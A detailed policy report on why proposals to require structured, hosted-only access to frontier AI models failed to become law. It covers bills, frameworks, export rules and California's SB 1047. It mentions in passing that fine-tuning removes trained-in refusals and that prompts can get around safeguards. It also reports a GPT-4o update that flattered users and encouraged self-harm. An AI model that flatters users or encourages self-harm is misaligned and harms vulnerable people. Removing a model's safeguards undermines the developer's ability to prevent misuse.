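# Why proposals to mandate structured access for frontier AI models failed to become law

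## What is structured access, and what would a law requiring it do?

Structured access is a way of letting people use an AI model without giving them the model itself. A user sends a request over the internet, the model runs on servers that its developer or a cloud company controls, and only the answer comes back. ChatGPT works like this. The alternative is to publish the model as a file that anyone can download, run and alter. From 2023 on, researchers, campaigners and some legislators proposed laws that would have required structured access for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Bills define "frontier" by the computing power used in training, cost, the developer's revenue or what the model can do. By early December 2026 no legislature had enacted such a law.

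### Weights, and what a developer gives up with them

The file holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that turn an input into an output. Training is expensive and running the trained model is comparatively cheap, so it matters a great deal who has the file. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training the larger of the two models took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips. Its 117 billion weights fill about 65 gigabytes, and the model runs on a single processor. Anyone who downloads the weights has the product of all that training and needs nothing further from OpenAI.

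An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People often call such models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that most of these releases leave out the training code and data, and that some, like Meta's Llama models, come with restrictive licences. These omissions and licence terms don't change what someone who has the weights can physically do with them. A hosted model is one that users can reach only through the host's servers. Some hosts offer only a chat window, others accept requests from outside programs, and a few let customers fine-tune the model (train it further on their own examples) without giving them the weights.

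A company that hosts a model can monitor how people use it, refuse requests, cut off a customer, fix a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the old version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares that episode with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month. OpenAI had no comparable way to reverse that release, as it had warned in the model card at the time.

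Most other controls also fail once people can run the model themselves. They can switch off filters that sit outside the model. Refusals trained into the weights are harder to remove, but further training does remove them, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint product of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, note that fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident, even when the data is harmless and commonly used. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it, and a person who wants the flaw has good reason to keep the old copy.

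Developers keep a little control over a model after releasing its weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) note in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that a developer can work with the sites that distribute its weights to stop further downloads. Companies that specialise in hosting other people's models also know which models they are running, so some monitoring is possible there. Neither measure works for copies on private machines.

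### Shevlane's definition and the argument from irreversibility

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gives the standard account of the idea. Toby Shevlane, a researcher at the University of Oxford, described an arrangement in which the developer uses technical and often bureaucratic means to control how a user interacts with an AI system. The controls are meant to prevent the user from doing harm with the system, deliberately or otherwise, and from escaping the restrictions by modifying or reproducing it. He compared this to a laboratory that prints DNA to order. Customers receive the DNA they asked for, while the lab keeps the printer and screens each order for anything that could go into a weapon.

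Structured access rests on the observation that software, including an AI model, is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Publishing a model's weights gives people both. Shevlane uses DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot, to show why withholding part of the information is a poor compromise. Its makers worried about offensive output, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then either got no text or found substitute code online and had a working copy of the model. Hosting a model avoids this problem by letting people use it without giving them the information needed to copy it. Shevlane also considered similar controls for models that run on the user's own machine, such as encrypting the weights, but called this an uphill struggle.

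The main argument for structured access is that it lets a developer correct a bad forecast, which is impossible once the weights are public. Developers cannot forecast well what people will do with a new model, and the answer may change as other tools appear that combine with it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) says that a release has no "undo" function. Tse and colleagues describe this as an asymmetry, because a developer can open a closed model at any later date but can never close an open one. So when there is a real chance that a model is dangerous, hosting it first causes some delay but keeps both options open.

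This is a good argument for delaying open release, but less clearly for anything else. Seger and colleagues concluded only that some highly capable models should not be open-sourced, "at least not initially". How long to wait depends on what would be lost by waiting and on the marginal risk, meaning the danger that a release adds beyond what existing models, the internet and other tools already allow. The argument has very little force for a model too weak to do serious damage. It also assumes that a hosted model's safeguards work and that its weights stay secure. Users can sometimes get around the safeguards with prompts, and a thief who copied the weights would put the developer in much the same position as if it had published them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports no known cases of publicly confirmed weight theft as of December 2025, but cites research suggesting that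 AI data centres might not withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### The case for open weights

Few people in this debate deny that publishing a model's weights is irreversible. Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (24 July 2026), signed by more than 200 companies and organisations, acknowledges that developers cannot control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace. Its signatories argue that prohibition is the wrong response, and many of their reasons are ones academics had been giving for years.

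Research is the most concrete of them. Some research into how a model produces its outputs requires the weights themselves. Kapoor and colleagues add that companies regularly retire hosted models, which makes it impossible to repeat experiments on them, and that a host's safety filters prevent certain studies, such as simulations of online behavior that include abusive users. Even with public weights, researchers can't answer many questions without the training data, such as where a model picked up a bias.

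The economic argument for open-weight models is that anyone with servers can offer one to customers. According to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, competition among these hosts pushes prices toward the cost of computing. A start-up or a university can build on a strong model without paying to train one. Open weights also help protect privacy. A hospital, for example, can run the model on its own machines without sending patient records elsewhere.

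Independence is harder to measure, but many advocates of open weights seem to care about it most. The developer of a hosted model alone decides what the model will and won't discuss, for every user. People who hold the weights can decide that for themselves, or adapt the model to a language that no large company considers worth supporting. Microsoft adds in its letter that relying on a few closed models is also a security risk, because it creates single points of failure.

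Shevlane anticipated the charge that structured access centralises power. He replied that publication lets people use the technology but gives nobody a say in how others use it. To share that power, he argued, society would have to put decisions about access under a wider system of rules, possibly with governments setting the standards. This seems right about accountability, but it does less for those who worry about dependence, because putting three hosts under a regulator would not give customers more hosts to choose from.

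Some proposals fall in between. Shevlane suggested that outside researchers could run tests on a private model without getting a copy of it, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that only credentialed researchers should be able to download the weights of models above a safety threshold. But recipients can pass the file on. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model, released in March 2023, as evidence that limits on who gets the weights are hard to enforce.

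### Four forms a mandate could take

Shevlane raised legal backing only as a possibility, and lawyers have not settled what it would consist of. *Where the Weight Lies* (Jennifer Tridgell, Chinmayi Sharma and John Speed Meyers, 4 November 2026) opens with the questions of what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could implement it. The proposals fall into four legal forms, which are easiest to compare through a hypothetical developer they would bind, called Tarn. Tarn has just trained a model close to the frontier and plans to upload the weights on Friday to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

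The bluntest form is a *ban on publishing weights above a threshold*. If the threshold is an amount of training compute, Tarn can calculate before training whether its model will exceed it. If the threshold is a level of capability, Tarn has to run tests, and sensible tests would include versions retrained as an attacker might retrain them, since some users will end up with such versions. (Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI deliberately trained copies toward biological and hacking skills to see how capable they would become.) If the model is above the threshold, Tarn can't publish the weights but may still sell access through its own servers. The drafters would also have to decide how to treat derivative models, which people make by altering someone else's model. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues for outlawing open models that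 fail a safety assessment, and points out that such a law could apply to sharing platforms and cloud companies as well as developers.

Under a *licence*, publication is still possible in principle, but Tarn can't upload on Friday because it must first send its test results to an agency and wait for permission. Seger and colleagues listed licensing among the tools governments might need, along with liability and fines. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026 would require government authorisation to develop or distribute certain advanced models. It was still in committee when Tom's Guide published *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. How restrictive a licence is depends mostly on the agency, because an agency that never approves a public download has imposed structured access, whatever the statute says.

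An *indirect mandate* rules out open weights without mentioning them. The usual example is a duty to be able to shut down every copy of a model, which California's legislature debated in 2024. Tarn can meet that duty on Thursday, while all the copies are on its own machines, but not after the first download on Friday, because, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains, there is no way to roll back all the copies of a published model. Tarn can therefore comply only by continuing to host the model itself. If the duty covered only copies that Tarn controls, Tarn could publish the weights and still comply. A duty to keep logs of how people use the model could have the same effect as a shutdown duty, and so could a duty to guarantee that its output always carries a label, since users can strip out labelling that the developer built into the weights.

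The last form is a *case-by-case power to block a release*. Tarn can upload its model on Friday without permission unless the government blocks that particular model first. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported a House bill of this type on 23 July 2026, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported a Senate draft on 14 September. When the trigger is an imminent catastrophe, such a measure amounts to an emergency order. The trigger can be narrow. Under a bill from October 2026, the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or injury to more than 50 people, according to Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, which relays reports by Reuters and Politico. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask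 a judge.

The effect of a blocking power on Tarn depends mainly on when the order arrives. An order that arrives on Thursday, before the release, works like a ban on one model. If it arrives the following Monday, it can make Tarn and Hugging Face take the file down, but people who downloaded it over the weekend still have their copies.

### What counts as failure

Of these four, a ban makes structured access the rule for every model above the threshold, and an indirect mandate does so in practice if its wording is strict. A licence makes structured access the default until the agency says otherwise. A case-by-case power leaves publication as the default, so it is only loosely a structured access mandate. This report includes it because much of the legislative effort had gone into such powers by late 2026.

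Proposals to mandate structured access have failed in the sense that no enacted rule makes it the default for any class of models, but the practice itself is well established. Seger and colleagues had already described in 2023 how OpenAI and Anthropic kept their best models on their own servers, partly out of concern about misuse and partly for competitive reasons. Either company could abandon the practice without breaking a structured access law.

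The European Union and some American states have passed laws on transparency and reporting for advanced models, but developers can comply with them and still publish their models' weights. The EU's AI Act partly exempts open models from its obligations, and companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice commit to tracking serious incidents and reporting them to the EU's AI Office.

One American rule partly resembled a structured access mandate. Federal export controls briefly included provisions on model weights, but *The Open Weight Paradox* recounts that the Commerce Department's export bureau began rescinding the rule on 13 May 2025 and told its officials not to enforce it. The controls dealt with sending weights abroad, so even in full force they would not have made hosting the default for a developer's domestic customers.

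Some pending proposals would instead encourage open release. The Manhattan Institute wants to protect leading labs from antitrust law if they commit to regularly releasing open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations. Other proposals may yet move toward control. On 1 December 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on advanced AI, and that a group of business leaders had called for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

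## Which proposals were made, and what became of each?

From September 2023 to the end of 2025, senators, researchers, campaigners, a government contractor and two state legislatures proposed controls on frontier models. Only some of these proposals dealt with open weights, and fewer would have stopped a developer from publishing them. None of the federal bills reached a vote.

### Two proposals from the autumn of 2023

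On 8 September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a framework outlining what a future AI bill should contain. Its first item was a licensing regime under an independent oversight body, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Companies would need a licence to develop "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, as quoted in DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023).

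The framework did not mention open weights, so the oversight body would have decided how to treat them. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of 2023, but none followed that year. A year later, *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, in the policy archive AGORA, still listed the framework as proposed and not enacted.

Seger and colleagues addressed open weights directly that autumn and were far more tentative. They explained why a government might want to regulate releases instead of relying on lawsuits. A court can make a developer pay for damage, but only after the damage is done, and the case is hard to prove when a criminal used the model to cause the harm. Only regulation can stop a release in advance. They recommended no particular law, however, because the right mix of policies would depend on circumstances. They did not claim that any existing model was too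 dangerous to publish, and they made no prediction about the next generation. They also warned that companies might use safety as an excuse to gain an advantage over competitors.

Seger and colleagues wanted a version of structured access that withheld some weights but gave outsiders other kinds of access. Researchers might use special interfaces that reveal more of a model than a public chat window does, or vetted recipients might download weights with a traceable fingerprint in each copy. An independent body could decide which researchers got access, so that developers couldn't pick only friendly ones. Neither of the later Senate bills described below would have guaranteed outside researchers access to a hosted model.

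### Gladstone's report and a model bill

Gladstone AI, a small company, made a much harsher proposal in March 2024. TIME reported that the US State Department had commissioned the work in November 2022 under a $250,000 contract. Its report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), called for temporary safeguards from the executive branch within one to three years, followed by a permanent regime from Congress. That regime would include a new federal agency to license frontier models, criminal and civil liability for harm, and emergency powers for fast-moving incidents.

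According to TIME, the report advised the authorities to "urgently" consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail time for violators. This advice was only to consider a ban, and it had no official standing because the report stated at the front that its views were not those of the State Department or the government.

Open weights fit badly into the plan because Harris and colleagues measured safety in "breakout" time, meaning how long an outsider would need to train, from scratch, a model equal to the best existing one. Their example rules aimed for a breakout time of 18 months for a model like GPT-4, even on worst-case assumptions. If a developer published the weights of such a model, an outsider would need only the time it takes to download them.

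Many readers took the report's numbers as recommendations. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the Gladstone Report* (2024), liked much of the plan's structure but thought its limits on training compute were too aggressive. Gladstone replied that the figures were only examples, since any fixed number would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but predicted that people would treat the numbers as proposals anyway. A reader of his post noted that a fixed compute limit also allows increasingly capable models as training methods improve.

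The Center for AI Policy, a Washington organisation, then turned part of Gladstone's plan into a model bill, a draft that outsiders write in the hope that a legislator will adopt it. Its *Model Legislation* (2024), dated 9 April, combined permits, monitoring of AI hardware, changes to civil liability, a dedicated government office and emergency powers. In its *Responsible Advanced AI Act* (2024), the group matched the draft to the part of Gladstone's plan that would create the licensing agency. The draft had no congressional sponsor at its launch, according to a Politico Pro report quoted in a forum post, *Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The group later wrote a successor, the Responsible AI Act of 2025, again as a model for lawmakers.

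### The Romney group: from a tiered licence to a power to block

Of all federal legislators in these years, a group of senators around Mitt Romney, a Republican, came closest to a structured access mandate. Their April 2024 framework suggested that frontier developers should need a licence before releasing a model, with tiers that would determine how widely they could share it. A low-risk model could qualify for open release, while a riskier one might go only to vetted customers or to the public in some limited form. This would have made structured access a legal requirement for every model above the lowest tier, though the senators did not use the term.

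The group introduced a bill on 19 December 2024 that dropped the tiers and replaced the licence with a power to prohibit releases. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, the announcement from the Office of Senator Maggie Hassan, one of the sponsors, traces the bill back to the framework. Under the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), a developer would test its model with an evaluation designed by a new office in the Commerce Department, then submit the results and give notice that it wanted to release the model. The office could open a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days, and could prohibit the release if the model posed insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks to national security. The developer could ask for a second review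 or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model would face up to ten years in prison.

The bill's definitions covered open-weight models. Deploying a model meant providing access to it outside the developer's custody, and the sponsors expressly included open-source release. Hosted and open models therefore faced the same test. Open models would have been less likely to pass if reviewers credited only safeguards that users can't remove, but the bill did not require this. It also counted anyone who fine-tunes a covered model as a developer. On a plain reading, a start-up that adapted a published frontier model and passed it on would have had to run the evaluation and notify the government itself.

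The bill's risk test was stricter than it looks. The office would have had to compare each model with what a person could do without access to any model the bill covered, so frontier models already in circulation would not have counted toward the baseline. A developer could not have defended a release with the usual marginal-risk argument that a competitor had already published something equally dangerous.

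The bill did not require developers to wait until the review was over, and it left the timetable to later regulations. That gap might not have mattered much for hosted models, but it could have made a prohibition useless against open weights.

The bill covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 had used the same number to trigger reporting duties, and most of the later measures use it too. The threshold was high enough that OpenAI could have published gpt-oss-120b without notifying anyone. The 2.1 million chip-hours that OpenAI reported for that model come to roughly 10²⁵ operations even if every chip ran at its full rated speed. The Secretary of Commerce would have had to review the definition at least every two years and recommend any changes to Congress.

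The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee. AIP's tracker page, *Preserving American Dominance in AI Act*, lists the bill's introduction as the only action. That Congress ended two weeks after the introduction, and Romney retired from the Senate then. The sponsors can hardly have expected a vote in two weeks, so the bill's main use was to put a detailed text on record for someone else to use.

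### The AI Diffusion rule

Export controls briefly covered model weights under the AI Diffusion rule, which the Commerce Department issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Most of the rule concerned sales of AI chips, but it also required a licence to send the weights of certain closed models abroad, with exceptions for companies based in closely allied countries.

The control on weights applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Published weights were exempt because American export law generally does not cover published information, and because the department judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed their risks for the time being. It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better model.

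Under the rule, a company might have needed a licence to copy its weights to a server in India, but it needed none to put the same file on Hugging Face, where people in India and everywhere else could download it. This made it legally easier to publish weights than to transfer them privately, which is close to the opposite of mandating structured access.

The Trump administration moved to rescind the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. It objected to the burden on American companies and to the ranking of friendly countries into tiers. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how officials viewed open weights, which the rule did not restrict.

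### Britain's missing bill

The British government promised a law on frontier models and then put it off. In the King's Speech of July 2024, which sets out the government's programme for Parliament, it said it would seek legislation to place requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but it did not list a bill. Ministers later talked mostly about making companies' voluntary commitments on safety testing binding. In 2025 they postponed the measure in favour of a broader AI bill, and by the end of that year they had published neither. Without a draft, nobody outside the government could tell whether the law would have covered open weights.

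### Blumenthal and Hawley return

On 29 September 2025, two years after their framework, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which did not require a licence. The bill would require anyone developing a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request. Releasing a model without taking part, including as open source, would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The duties would also apply to anyone who substantially modified such a model for commercial use, including some companies that build on published weights.

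The department would test for dangers such as a model escaping its operators' control or a foreign adversary using it as a weapon, and then give the developer a report. The developer would not have to pass the tests. If it cooperated fully, it could lawfully publish the model's weights the day after receiving an alarming report.

The senators said they wanted to gather evidence before deciding on permanent rules. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for federal oversight, including recommendations on licensing. It would also prepare options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, including nationalisation. Any change to the 10²⁶ threshold would need Congress's approval, which would protect developers from an agency seeking to expand its reach but make it harder to keep the threshold current.

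In June 2026, LegiSletter's tracker page for S. 2938 still listed the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee as its latest action. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

### What California and New York passed instead

On the day Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their bill, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53, a year after vetoing the stricter SB 1047. SB 53 requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when they release a new frontier model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

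SB 53 does not prevent developers from publishing weights. It requires them to explain in their safety frameworks how they protect their *unreleased* weights from theft and tampering, which implies that some developers will release weights.

New York's legislature at first went further, passing the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. According to the Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*, written while Governor Kathy Hochul was still deciding whether to sign, the bill targeted models that cost more than $100 million to train. It was meant to prevent "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The version the legislature passed prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of such harm.

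That prohibition could have worked as an indirect mandate for structured access. A developer planning to publish weights would have had to consider what people might do with the model after removing its safeguards. For a sufficiently capable model, the developer might have concluded that only a hosted release was reasonable. But "unreasonable" is open to interpretation, and a court could equally have accepted that one more open model added little to the danger.

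Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after the legislature's leaders agreed to amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and replaced most of the original text with provisions modelled on SB 53. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and a new state office will oversee them. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). A developer that meets these duties may publish its models' weights in New York, as it may in California.

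### The record as a whole

| Date and proposer | Legal form | Threshold | Treatment of open weights | Furthest stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2023: Blumenthal and Hawley's framework | Licence to develop | Models such as GPT-4, and high-risk uses | Not mentioned | Announced |
| Autumn 2023: Seger and colleagues | Licensing, liability and fines as options | Risk assessment of each model | Withhold at first if risks outweigh benefits | Research paper |
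| March 2024: Harris and colleagues | Licence, with a possible criminal ban | For a new agency to set | Consider outlawing publication | Commissioned report |
| April 2024: Center for AI Policy | Permits and emergency powers | Advanced AI systems | Subject to the permit scheme | Model bill, no sponsor at launch |
| April 2024: Romney group's framework | Tiered licence | 10²⁶ operations | Open release for low-risk models only | Published outline |
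| July 2024: UK government | Unspecified requirements | "Most powerful" models | Unspecified | Promised, then postponed |
| Dec 2024: Romney group's bill | Power to block a release | 10²⁶ operations | Same review as hosted models | Referred to committee, lapsed |
| Jan 2025: AI Diffusion rule | Export licence | 10²⁶ operations, closed models only | Exempt | Issued, rescinded May 2025 |
| June 2025: RAISE Act as first passed | Ban on unreasonably risky deployment | $100 million training cost | Possible indirect mandate | Passed both chambers, then rewritten |
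| Sept 2025: Hawley and Blumenthal's bill | Compulsory testing | 10²⁶ operations | Lawful for developers who take part | In committee as of June 2026 |
| Sept 2025: SB 53 | Disclosure | 10²⁶ operations, more duties above $500 million revenue | Lawful | In force |
| Dec 2025: RAISE Act as signed and amended | Disclosure | Close to SB 53's | Lawful | Takes effect January 2027 |

None of these bills used the term "structured access". NTIA, an agency of the Commerce Department, did use it in *Policy Approaches*, which listed a structured access or staged release regime among the government's options. The agency thought that restricting certain models trained on biological data might make biological weapons harder to acquire, but that restrictions on weights would also make advanced models less transparent. The Romney group's framework proposed something close to such a regime in April 2024, but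 the group's December bill left it out.

The federal proposals also grew weaker. In 2023, Blumenthal and Hawley proposed that developers need a licence before building a model. By 2025 they were asking only for a test, which developers would not have to pass. Between those two proposals, the Romney group had proposed a power to block releases, which did not reappear until the bills of 2026.

Congress never took up most of these proposals, so it would be misleading to call them defeated. Most bills introduced in any Congress die in committee, and no one has to explain why. A committee's inaction may reflect determined opposition, but it could just as easily reflect a lack of interest. The Romney group introduced its bill with two weeks left on the calendar, so its failure is especially weak evidence of what senators thought of it.

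In both California and New York, the legislature approved the stricter version and the governor kept it from becoming law. Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with its prohibition on unreasonably risky deployment intact, but Hochul negotiated the prohibition out.

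## Why was California's SB 1047 vetoed?

SB 1047 is the best-documented of these failures. Both chambers of California's legislature passed it, committee staff analysed successive drafts at length, and Governor Gavin Newsom explained his veto in writing. The bill he vetoed on 29 September differed greatly from the version that critics attacked in early 2024 as a ban on open-weight models, and his written reasons did not mention open weights.

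### The bill as introduced

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* on 7 February 2024. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and any model likely to perform about as well on common benchmarks. It had no cost threshold, so it would also have applied to a developer that found a cheap way to match frontier models.

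Before training a covered model, the developer had to determine whether it could rule out a "hazardous capability", meaning one that would make certain disasters significantly easier to cause. These were mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, at least $500 million of damage from either cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or crimes a model committed on its own, and anything comparably severe. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model to bring it out. A developer that could rule out all such capabilities certified this under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the remaining duties.

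Under the bill, a developer that couldn't rule out its model being used to cause a disaster had to write a safety protocol, protect the weights from theft and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of the model. Before releasing the model, it had to add safeguards to stop anyone from causing a disaster with it or a derivative model. If an unreasonable risk remained, it could not release the model. The attorney general could seek fines of up to 10 percent of the model's development cost, or 30 percent for repeat violations. After actual harm or an imminent threat, a court could order the developer to delete the weights.

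Critics who called SB 1047 an indirect ban on open weights were mostly thinking of its shutdown duty. The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, "including all copies and derivative models", on every computer in the custody, control or possession of "a person", without specifying which person. If that meant only the developer, the duty was easy to meet. But in its analysis for a hearing on 2 April 2024, the Senate Judiciary Committee described the duty as a "kill switch" covering all copies and derivatives on all computers. Under that reading, a developer could comply only by never letting anyone else have the weights.

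The bill never banned all open frontier models, because it exempted those without hazardous capabilities, but the exemption was hard to get. The Senate Judiciary Committee thought most developers would probably be unable to claim it before training. Developers could test again after training, but they would then have to rule out any dangerous capability, including any that skilled outsiders might add later. The bill therefore made hosting the default for models above the threshold and allowed publication only as an exception.

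The rules on derivative models had a similar effect. They counted any altered copy as a derivative, however much someone else had retrained it, and required the original developer to take reasonable steps to prevent disasters caused with it. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that liability should rest with the user who intended the harm, because a developer can't foresee or block every use. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, replied in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that ending the developer's responsibility at the first fine-tune would be much like having no rules for open models, since their safeguards are trivial to undo. Both arguments had merit, because the developer of an open model is the last party that can prevent its misuse but can no longer do so once the model is released.

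### What the amendments changed

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* lists five amended versions dated between 5 June and 22 August 2024. The table compares the February text with the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the version that reached Newsom in September.

| Provision | As introduced | As sent to Newsom |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10²⁶ operations, or similar performance | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in computing costs |
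| Safety standard | Reasonably exclude the possibility of a hazardous capability, or add safeguards | Take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| Full shutdown | All copies and derivatives | Only copies and derivatives that the developer controls |
| Fine-tuning by others | Never makes them the responsible developer | Makes them the developer above 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million |
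| False statements to the state | Perjury | Civil penalties |
| Fines on developers | For any violation, based on development cost | Only after harm or an imminent threat, based on computing cost |
| Court orders against a developer | Only after harm or an imminent threat | For any violation |

The legislature narrowed the shutdown duty in stages. By early June it covered only computers controlled by the developer or a data-centre operator, with an exception for models offered to everyone on the same licence terms. The Chamber of Commerce complained that the exception was hard to interpret. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a simpler rule in its analysis for a hearing on 18 June 2024, excluding derivatives beyond the developer's control. The bill counted even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the duty would not cover downloaded copies outside the developer's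 control. The final text also excluded original models beyond the developer's control. Committee staff wrote that the open-source community could "rest easy", since the models people downloaded would contain no kill switch.

Responsibility for fine-tuned models was harder to settle. The June draft held the original developer responsible for its model until someone else had retrained it using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly a third of the computing power needed to bring a model under the bill. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of retraining. They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), and OpenAI's own statement that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens.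 By those figures, a model's behaviour can change after retraining on about 65 million times less text than it was first trained on.

The committee responded by letting regulators adjust the threshold from 2027. In August, Wiener added a $10 million minimum that no agency could change. According to the sponsors' *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, anyone who spent less than that on fine-tuning had no obligations under the bill. This was a real concession to start-ups and universities that build on published models, but it did much less for a company like Meta, which would be publishing the original model.

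Other August changes softened the bill for every developer. Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance", which had replaced the February standard, with "reasonable care", a familiar test from negligence law. He also dropped the Frontier Model Division, a proposed new regulator, as Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reported. An earlier amendment, in June, had made the bill stricter. The committee removed the exemption for models without hazardous capabilities, so the developer of even a harmless covered model would have had to write a protocol and assess the risks before publishing it.

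### Could a developer still have published its weights?

If Tarn, the hypothetical developer from earlier, had wanted to publish a covered model under the final text, the shutdown duty would no longer have prevented it. But Tarn's safety protocol would have had to explain in detail how its tests allowed for later modifications, which the bill defined to include fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. Tarn also couldn't have released the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a derivative, would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

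If Tarn's tests showed that a retrained copy could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, Tarn would have struggled to justify publishing the model. A competitor hosting an equally capable model might have been able to justify offering it by monitoring users and refusing dangerous requests. The final bill therefore still favoured structured access for models this dangerous, and its supporters would have regarded that as the bill's purpose.

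For a model that was powerful but not clearly dangerous, the answer would have depended on what a court considered reasonable. The bill told courts to consider the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with those of similar companies. It also excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. This exclusion was of limited help to open developers because other covered models did not count as "elsewhere". The Romney group's later Senate bill had a similar restriction.

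Read literally, the definition of a derivative excluded fine-tuned copies if the fine-tuning had cost $10 million or less, including copies cheaply retrained to remove a model's refusals. The legislature almost certainly didn't intend this, since the protocol had to cover so much about later modifications. A court might have had to decide whether Tarn remained responsible for such copies.

This uncertainty was the open-weight critics' best remaining argument. The maximum fine for a first violation was 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, or at least $10 million, and damages could be added. A cautious legal department might have told Tarn to keep a borderline model on its own servers. Roll Call quoted Mozilla, which develops the Firefox browser, as saying that the bill's wording would probably have shut out players building on open source, from Meta to academics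 and non-profits. The bill could have shut out academics and non-profits only indirectly, because it placed no duties on anyone who spent less than $10 million fine-tuning a model. But if Meta had stopped publishing its models, these groups would have had fewer strong ones to work with.

Nobody can test that prediction because the bill never took effect. Its immediate reach would have been small, since staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection estimated in June 2024 that a model would need about ten times the computing power of any existing one to be covered. "Indirect ban" was a fair description of the February text for models whose developers couldn't rule out disaster. By August it was an exaggeration, though the bill still placed a heavier burden on models with published weights than on hosted models.

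### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1 on 21 May 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. The Assembly passed an amended version by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it the next day by 30 to 9. Opposition in the Senate had grown even though the bill had become weaker. This followed what *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) called an intense lobbying campaign by the tech industry. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of each house, which in the Assembly is 54 votes, six more than the bill had received.

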